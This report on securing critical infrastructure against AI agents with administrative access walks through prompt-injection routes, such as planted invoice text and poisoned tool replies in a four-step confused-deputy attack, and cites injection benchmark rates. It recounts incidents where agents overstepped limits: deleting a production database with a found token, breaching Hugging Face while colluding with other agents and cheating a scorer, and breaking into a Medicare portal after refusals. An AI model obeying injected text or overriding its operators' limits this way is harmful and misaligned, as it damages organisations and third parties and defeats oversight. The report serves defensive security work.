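# Securing critical infrastructure against AI agents with administrative access to enterprise systems

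## How AI agents come to hold administrative access

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. It can install a security update, for example, rather than only explain how to do so as a chatbot would. Agents are useful to companies that run power networks, water supplies, hospitals and banks because much of the work of keeping their computers running and paying their suppliers is repetitive. To take over this work, an agent needs the same kind of rights as the people who do it, such as permission to change a server in order to patch it, or some control over the company's money in order to pay an invoice.

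*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with government security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. It advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Patching servers and paying suppliers are hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. A company that uses agents for such work anyway has to work out which rights the agents need.

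Such a company runs both enterprise systems and operational technology (OT). Enterprise systems handle office and business work: accounts, email, cloud services, purchasing, payroll and payments. OT is the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Administrative access, also called privileged access, is the right to change systems, accounts, security settings or records that ordinary users cannot change. Someone who can alter a supplier's bank details has administrative access, as does someone who can reset passwords.

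Since Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, US executive agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) as their term for artificial intelligence. The term implies no particular level of capability, so an "SI" system in an official document may be an ordinary agent.

### From an instruction to a changed system

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes agents as language models combined with tools, credentials and an objective. The Australian Signals Directorate adds memory and external data sources. The model takes in and produces text, and cannot act on a server by itself. Tools are the programs that search, write, install software or make payments. A credential is the password, key or token that proves to another computer which account a request comes from. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or tasks. The objective can be as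 loose as the Directorate's example of minimising a server's downtime.

Suppose an administrator types a request to install this month's security update on the billing servers. A controlling program, which connects the model to all other systems, combines the request with the agent's standing instructions, its stored notes and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a search of the equipment inventory for billing servers. The controlling program runs the search, using a credential that the inventory system accepts, and adds the resulting list to the model's next input. The agent fetches the software maker's notes on the update in the same way and finds that each server has to restart afterwards.

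The model then writes a tool call that names the deployment tool, the update and the first server on the list. The tool presents its credential, and the server confirms that the account may install software and installs the update. The result returns to the model as more text, and the loop continues until the model writes a final report instead of another tool call.

The server in this sequence checks only whether the account has the right to install software. It does not check whether anyone asked for the update or whether the model picked the right machine. A company can add a stricter check with a policy decision point, a service outside the agent that allows or refuses each requested action under written rules.

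The model also receives the administrator's request and the software maker's notes as one body of text. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead an agent to take different actions, and that some agents start sub-agents for parts of a task. Whoever sets the permissions therefore has to guess what the agent will need. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fixed set of permissions sufficient for every task will often exceed what any particular task requires.

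### Three routes to access

Parkinson and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can receive authority. A user can delegate it, or the organisation can issue it to the agent's own identity. An agent can also log in through a service account that other programs already use, a route that predates AI agents.

Delegated access is access an agent uses on behalf of a particular person, limited by that person's rights, which can be very broad. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a service that stores software projects, with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. It needs only two of them, both read-only, to summarise one project's open issues. If the user is an administrator, an agent connected this way has administrative access.

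The target system's log typically shows the administrator's name, the action and the time. Some systems also record which application the request came through. Without that record, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the administrator or the agent deleted an account.

An agent identity is an account and cryptographic credential that only one agent uses. Log entries name the agent, so an investigator can separate its actions from everyone else's. But if twenty employees send requests to the same agent, the entries don't identify who made each request unless the agent's software passes along a name or task number. The agent's rights also stay the same whoever is asking, so a junior employee may be able to use it to obtain what the company's rules deny them. Security engineers call a program with high privileges a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges induces it to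 act for them.

Giving an agent a shared service account is convenient because the account already exists, has the necessary rights and has its password stored in a configuration file. But if a backup program, a deployment script and an agent all log in through the same account, the log entry for a deleted file doesn't show which of them deleted it. Cutting off the agent quickly also means changing a password that the other two need. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when the keys are static, shared across several agents or poorly protected, and a shared account makes at least the first two likely.

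Organisations can fill some of these gaps from the agent's own records of its prompts and tool calls, if they keep those records and can match them to the entries in the target system. This is laborious because, according to the Directorate, such records are large, often repetitive and loosely structured. The Directorate also notes that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity look legitimate in audit logs, even when an attacker is behind them.

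None of the three routes requires giving an agent more access than its task needs. Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, holds that a person or program should get only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Just-in-time access applies this principle strictly, by issuing rights for one task and withdrawing them when the task ends. In practice, excess access is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privileges in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. These figures cover accounts and scripts in general, so the practice of granting too much access predates agents.

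Agents may worsen the problem of excessive access by choosing tools with more privilege than they need. In tests across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. People usually grant broad access for mundane reasons. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's illustrative scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only at initial deployment.

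### An electricity distributor and its two agents

As a hypothetical example, a regional electricity distributor has 600,000 customers. It owns the local lines and substations, which a control room operates through operational technology (OT). The company has two AI agents, both on the office side, and neither has an account on the control systems.

| | Patching agent | Supplier-payment agent |
|---|---|---|
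| Task | Installs software updates on office computers and servers | Checks suppliers' invoices and pays them |
| Route to access | A shared service account that backup and deployment scripts also use | Delegated access from an accounts clerk for email and contracts; an agent identity in the finance system |
| Can read | Equipment inventory, software makers' update notes, system logs | Accounts mailbox, purchase orders, contracts, supplier records |
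| Can change | Software, files (log files included) and firewall settings on 2,000 laptops and 300 servers (assumed) | Supplier records, including bank details; payment instructions |
| Can do without approval | Install updates and restart any of those machines | Release payments of up to £10,000 each (assumed) |

Either agent could cause harm beyond the office. Electricity keeps flowing if payroll stops for a day, but the people who keep it flowing depend on enterprise systems for almost everything they do. Field engineers log in with accounts in the office directory to receive their work orders. Engineers and equipment makers use remote-access tools to work on substations from a distance. The gateway for those connections, on the boundary between the office and the plant, is one of the 300 servers that the patching agent can change. Returning a damaged transformer to service depends on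 the supplier's contract, address and payment records.

Failures in these dependencies can take different amounts of time to affect a repair. A fault in the accounts or the gateway could hamper it within minutes, whereas unpaid contractors might keep turning up for weeks.

An agent's blast radius is everything that can be damaged if the agent fails or someone takes it over. For the patching agent, that means an assumed 2,300 machines, plus whatever relies on them. Because the agent's account is shared, a thief who takes the password from an old backup script gets the same access without compromising the agent.

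The payment agent handles far fewer systems, but its access breaks separation of duties, the rule finance departments rely on to prevent any single person or program from completing a sensitive process alone. The agent can replace a supplier's bank details and then release a payment to the new account. An attacker could exploit that combination. Harm could also come from an error or from an uninstructed action, meaning a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. The patching agent would take an uninstructed action if, without being asked, it switched off a firewall that was blocking an update.

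### How common such agents are

Finance has the best figures on agent deployment. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on the fourth AI survey that the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which asked detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

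The headline figure is weak evidence of administrative rights. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) explains that most of these agents make recommendations, while people decide and execute. The smaller figures DIGIT reports are better evidence. Some 46% of full respondents had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or executing trades, or planned to in the coming year, so the distributor, with its payment agent, would be in a small minority if it were a bank.

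These categories describe how freely an agent acts, not what it can reach. An agent that waits for approval at every step may still hold an administrator's credentials. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

A broader international survey found lower adoption. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, and 52% reported active adoption of agentic AI. That total comprises 29% running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions, with 37% having fewer than 50 employees. Adoption was 57% among young technology-based firms and 45% among traditional institutions. The 45% figure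 is probably the better guide for banks on which a country depends.

Estimates of agentic AI use in Hong Kong's financial sector vary widely depending on who is surveyed. The city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agentic AI in their operations and 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, a Chinese-language news report. In a research institute's survey of the city's financial institutions between January and July, only 13% used agentic AI and another 56% planned to, according to Zhou (2026) in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*. More relevant to access, 90% of respondents to the regulator's survey had connected AI tools of some kind to internal systems.

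Evidence from energy companies is thinner and inconsistent. S&P Global reports that 27% of energy and utility companies describe agentic AI as "fully integrated", a share expected to reach 38% within twelve months. Deloitte finds that 20% of companies in energy, resources and industrials have reached at least moderate adoption, below the level across industries generally. S&P Global's figure is higher even though full integration is a stricter standard than moderate adoption, which suggests that the two groups of respondents, or their definitions of an agent, differ considerably. Both surveys show that a substantial minority of energy companies use agents, but neither percentage indicates how many of those agents can change a server or move money. The figures also do not cover hospitals or show water companies separately.

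## How attackers use an agent's privileges

An attacker can misuse an agent's privileges by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, stealing the credentials it logs in with, or taking over a tool or supplier it relies on. A better language model protects against only some of these attacks. Hidden instructions work only if the model follows them, but an attacker can use stolen credentials without the model, and a compromised tool can do damage with or without the model's involvement.

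### Instructions in an email, document or tool result

An attacker needs little more than the address of the accounts mailbox to use prompt injection against the distributor's payment agent. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking invoice containing text that tells the agent to replace a real supplier's bank details. The agent opens the invoice because its job is to check invoices. If the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction, it calls the tool that edits supplier records, and the finance system accepts the change because the agent's account has permission to edit those records. If the supplier's next payment is £10,000 or less, it then goes to the attacker without anyone's approval.

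Fraudsters used forged invoices to deceive human clerks long before AI. A false statement about a bank account can deceive an agent as well as a clerk, but the agent may also obey an instruction in the invoice addressed to the software processing it, which a clerk would not.

The patching agent doesn't read supplier email, but it does read software makers' update notes, and an attacker who can edit a page of those notes can plant instructions for the agent there. Search results, comments in shared software projects and the output of other programs can carry instructions in the same way. Anthropic points out in the system card for its Claude Opus 5 model (2026) that hidden text on one public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page, which means the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim.

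After a successful prompt injection, the finance system's log shows a permitted change, made by the agent's account from its usual network address. The attacker's text remains in the mailbox and in the agent's record of what it read, if the company keeps one. Someone has to suspect that the change was wrong before an investigator can connect it to that text, and the agent's report to its user may give no sign of a problem.

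### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks that had to succeed and stay hidden from the user. Its figures come from a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and let the participant control one piece of material the agent would read.

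In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox, and succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored whether the agent's final answer concealed the attack.

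Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, because participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A criminal writing to the distributor's accounts mailbox would have to guess both. However, participants could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent, as a criminal could.

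All 13 models were from 2025. Anthropic's system card gives figures for 2026 models, based on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. Anthropic chose attacks that had worked on several models and replayed them in 28 new scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol was considerably more vulnerable, at 3.1% and 20.0%. Against GPT 5.6 Luna, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

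Anthropic ran these tests on its own products and its competitors'. It tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so this difference doesn't favour Claude. But Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, and some of the improvement may come from familiarity with attacks of this type. Buyers have few other figures. According to a 2026 comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test with known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

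A model that resists a fixed list of attacks can still fail against new ones, so Anthropic also ran tests with attackers who revise their attempts based on what works. For coding and computer use (operating a screen with mouse and keyboard), it used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. For browser use, it used attacks by professional testers. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting.

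| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | No successes |

In coding, about one attempt in 180 (0.56%) succeeded, yet the attacker broke a third of the scenarios within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 67% of them (1 − 0.9944^200), twice what Anthropic measured. The measured figure is probably lower because some tasks are easy to attack while others withstand hundreds of attempts. An operator would therefore learn more from identifying which of its agent's tasks are easy to attack than from an average success rate across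 all of them.

The table also doesn't show how well coding attacks developed against Opus 5 itself would work, because Anthropic optimised Shade's attacks against earlier models before running them on Opus 5. A public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for working attacks on the new model, was still in preparation when the system card came out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty against agents in the form companies deploy. The bounty's results should be a better guide to real exposure.

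The task can matter as much as the model. For *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) built a minimal agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and gave it five tools, including one that could run any command. Goel planted instructions in a software project's files, and the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. Ten runs of one scenario don't establish a general rate, but they show how badly a simple, powerful agent can perform in unfavourable conditions.

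### What filters and better training can do

Anthropic uses filters, which it calls probes, to check each tool result for text resembling an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products, a second program also checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. With both safeguards, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser test fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

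No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios with both safeguards on. This is a strong result, but it doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. By the "rule of three", the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by 129, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios.

The probes alone were less effective. In the coding test, they cut successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two-thirds but barely reduced them against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, where the success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend filters but caution that controls on an agent's input only "partially mitigate" the common risks.

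A filter must classify instructions as legitimate or malicious from the text, and much legitimate business text consists of instructions. Update notes include steps for stopping a service, changing a setting and restarting the machine. Invoices specify the account to be paid, and suppliers do sometimes change banks. Goel observes that the line between malicious and legitimate input is often blurry. A filter strict enough to stop every suspicious bank change would also delay genuine invoices, and the accounts department would soon ask for it to be loosened.

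Attackers can exploit this overlap by asking for actions that fit the task. The competition's organisers designed its harmful actions to resemble the agent's ongoing work, so marking an email as read counted as an attack. Attackers can also keep rewriting a message until it gets past the defences. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

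The case for relying on better-trained models is that they are improving quickly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks in coding fell from 7.03% of attempts to 0.56%, before any filter was applied. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since dropped that benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum. A lower success rate per attempt also forces an attacker to try more often, and every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice.

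This progress has been uneven. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, though both come from the same developer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to injection, so operators can't assume that a more capable model is safer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the new results alongside OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

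The figures are compatible with both views. Training has made injection much harder against the best models, but an attacker can send the same email to a thousand companies. If 0.2% of their agents followed it (an assumption, since benchmark rates don't carry over directly to real mailboxes), two companies would still pay the wrong supplier. If their agents can release money by themselves, the agents' privileges determine how much those companies lose.

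### Stolen credentials and the Drift theft

An attacker with a copy of an agent's key or token can bypass the model, log in to the target system from another computer, and use whatever rights the credential carries. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agentic systems attract attackers partly because they hold the keys to so many connected tools and services. An investigator's best clue is a mismatch between the target's log and the agent's own records. The log will show a valid login by the agent's account, probably from an unfamiliar address, but the agent's records will show nothing for that time.

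The best-documented case is the theft of Drift's access tokens in 2025. Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these businesses had connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept customer records and support correspondence. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a password.

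Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated the breach. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded material from several software projects and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained the tokens for customers' connections.

From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems. They also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift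 tokens on 20 August.

A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the theft had "potentially impacted" over 700 organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), a figure that reports often give as the number of victims. By the following month, 22 companies had confirmed an impact (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number of victims is probably between the two, since companies can lose data without announcing it.

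One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline from its logs. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August with the stolen credential. Over the next few days, they listed the types of record it held, counted them and looked up how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August, they switched to a different address and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Less than half a minute later, they deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

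Salesforce and Salesloft alerted Cloudflare to the theft on 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare then reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs and found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, where customers had pasted them while asking for help.

Evidence of misuse was available from the first login. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, so a login from anywhere else was suspect. Some of the attackers' connections came through Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, and a website chat tool has no obvious reason to use it. But Salesforce's systems accepted valid tokens, so a customer would have had to check where the tokens were being used from to notice the misuse. Cloudflare admits that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to capture.

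The attackers took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment and used them from their own Python program. CyberScoop's headline correctly links the theft to an AI agent, but neither Larsen and colleagues nor Clari/Salesloft describes the attackers instructing or deceiving Drift's language model. Better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference, and a calendar plug-in or mailing-list tool with the same rights would have exposed the same records.

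The AI product contributed to the theft by giving hundreds of companies a reason to connect a website chat window to their customer records and leave the resulting tokens with a single supplier. Cloudflare had installed Drift so that visitors to its site could get in touch, which does not seem to require the right to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to cut each outside application's rights to the minimum and to restrict the addresses it can connect from. Short-lived credentials would also have given the thieves less time. These measures were all sound advice for integrations before any of them contained a language model.

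### Compromised tools and the confused deputy

An attacker who takes over a tool starts with little authority, perhaps only the ability to answer a lookup request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several ways to gain control of a tool. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one, or exploit a tool that loads new software packages while it runs. A persuasive description makes agents more likely to choose the attacker's tool. An attacker can also compromise the maker of a genuine tool that a company has already installed, as happened to Drift's customers.

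The Directorate's hypothetical procurement agent, the one with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, shows how an attacker can turn such a foothold into money. Other agents have gradually come to trust its output. The attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. The Directorate doesn't specify the tool, but suppose it looks up suppliers' company registration numbers. The attack could then proceed as follows:

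1. The agent calls the lookup tool while renewing a supplier's contract. The tool returns the correct number, followed by an instruction from the attacker to change the payment terms and the account to be paid.
2. The controlling program adds the whole reply to the model's input, and the model acts on the instruction. The lookup tool has no access to contracts, but the agent does.
3. The contract system confirms that the agent may edit contracts, and saves the new terms.
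4. The agent approves an invoice that now matches the altered contract. Any other agent that relies on its approval passes the payment on.

This is a confused deputy attack. Every system checks the agent's permission, but none checks whose request the agent is carrying out. No alert goes off, and the logs show the procurement agent amending a contract and approving a payment, as it does every day. The only anomaly is the extra text in the lookup tool's reply, which an investigator can find only if the organisation stores full tool results.

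If the tool runs on the same machine as the agent, it may be able to read the agent's credentials directly, without manipulating the model. In all ten runs of Goel's experiment, an agent that executed untrusted commands accessed secrets stored in its environment. An attacker who obtains a credential this way can use it as the Drift thieves did, and leaves a similar trail.

The procurement attack in the four steps above depends on AI, unlike the Drift theft. Barring a flaw in its code, a conventional purchasing program would read the registration number from the expected field and ignore the rest of the reply. A language model reads the whole reply and can respond with any tool the agent has, which gives the attacker a path from the lookup tool to the contract system. As with any integration, the size of the loss depends on the agent's rights. If the agent could edit contracts but not approve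 payments, the attacker could get a contract altered but would still need a person to make a payment under it.

Excessive rights can also let an attacker spread from one compromised component to others. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants the component broad access at start-up. The system then relies on that original permission instead of checking each request. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

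Sometimes the attacker is an employee who asks a shared agent for something the company's rules deny them. Goel points out that an attacker who takes over an ordinary employee's account can make the same request. The Directorate gives the example of an insider outside the privileged IT group who asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The distributor's patching agent could also delete log entries, since it can change log files on all 2,300 machines, and those entries might include ones an investigator would later need.

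## How agents cause damage without an attacker

An agent with administrative access can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. It may misread a request, take a harmful shortcut to the stated goal, or knowingly go beyond what its operator permits. "Knowingly" here means only that the agent goes ahead after its written reasoning mentions a limit or a system refuses its request. A clearer instruction can prevent a misreading, but it does little to stop an agent that has read the instruction and disregards it.

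### Misreadings, shortcuts and overstepping

Suppose an administrator at the electricity distributor asks the patching agent to "clear the old updates off the billing servers". She means the leftover installation files, which are filling the disks, but the agent uninstalls the updates themselves and restarts the servers. Billing stops for the morning, and the servers come back with the security holes that the updates had closed. The misreading causes an outage because the agent's account can remove software from 300 servers. An ordinary user's account would have produced an error message.

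A shortcut can be harder to notice because the agent does achieve what its user asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that was asked to reserve a gym class. The assistant booked the place earlier than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from the waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, which means finding a loophole that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

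If the distributor told its payment agent to leave no invoice overdue, the agent could comply by paying invoices that the distributor disputes. It could also change 30-day payment terms to 90-day terms in the supplier records. Either way, the monthly report would show no overdue invoices. The distributor would discover the problem when it tried to recover the money, or when an unpaid contractor stopped responding.

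An agent can often overstep because its account permits actions that its instructions forbid. The distributor might tell the patching agent not to restart the remote-access gateway during a storm. If an update can't finish without a restart, the agent may note the instruction, conclude that finishing the update matters more, and restart the gateway. The gateway accepts the command because the ban exists only as text in the model's input, and engineers lose their connection to the substations when they most need it.

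### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on 25 April 2026. He wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", meaning Friday 24 April. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) also places it on a Friday afternoon.

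The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a blog post on bubbles.town, it was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the service, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

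PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway also accepted it for deleting storage, including the volume that held the live customer database, and did not ask for confirmation. A single request wiped the volume in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. That explanation is probably incomplete. The agent may well have misjudged what the volume contained, but it also searched for a credential it had not been given for this job. Neither error would have caused harm if the token it found had been limited to web domains.

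According to Crane's subtitle, the agent "confessed in writing". The confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself composes its answer after the event. When Anthropic questioned another of its models about a different incident, the answers were inconsistent and changed with details such as who the model had been told would see them. The sequence of tool calls and the token's permissions are better evidence.

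Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The OECD's entry lists a 30-hour outage. That figure may come from the "30-hour timeline" in Crane's subtitle, which does not necessarily mean that customers had no service for the full 30 hours.

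Most of the detail comes from Crane, an aggrieved customer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes him blaming both Cursor and Railway for "systemic failures". But Railway restored the data, which confirms that the database was gone. The distributor's patching agent could likewise destroy both the original data and the backups if the backups are on servers that its account can change.

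### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets.

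OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks the agents could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and Redwood Research, explain that some tasks were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the specified flaw in the way the test required.

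OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. Some 700 joined the attack. These were a minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, and most of the activity came from one unusually persistent internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary of the findings, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product.

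The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI's timeline adds credentials for databases, code and cloud services, and describes administrator-level access across several groups of servers, whereas its main text mentions full control of one server. Agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

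Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it was still trying to get the solution. Another held off running code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation even though that agent had no authority to give it. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

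The attack could not have raised their scores. Most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI and the investigators differ over what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The difference matters because hiding the answers removes the first motive but not the second. In neither account did the agents intend harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive also saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,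 companies say*.

The extent of the damage has had less independent scrutiny than the agents' behaviour. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise or the effectiveness of its safeguards, so we depend on the two companies' own accounts of what the agents reached. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also accessed other outside systems.

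Unlike these agents, a patching agent has no instructions to attack anything, which should make such behaviour much less likely. But it starts with the administrative access that the OpenAI agents spent days acquiring.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent assigned to look up public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government website. The site was a portal where researchers and academics get aggregated statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

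Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, places the intrusion between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains the earlier date in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal refused the agent certain information and the agent then chose to "scale the fence". Those refusals make this a case of overstepping, rather than of an agent mistakenly assuming that access was allowed.

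OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in an email that the agent could run commands on the server without a private account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. The agency classed the impact as low. That rating seems to reflect what the agent did rather than everything it could have done, since an agent that can create files on a server may be able to do more damage.

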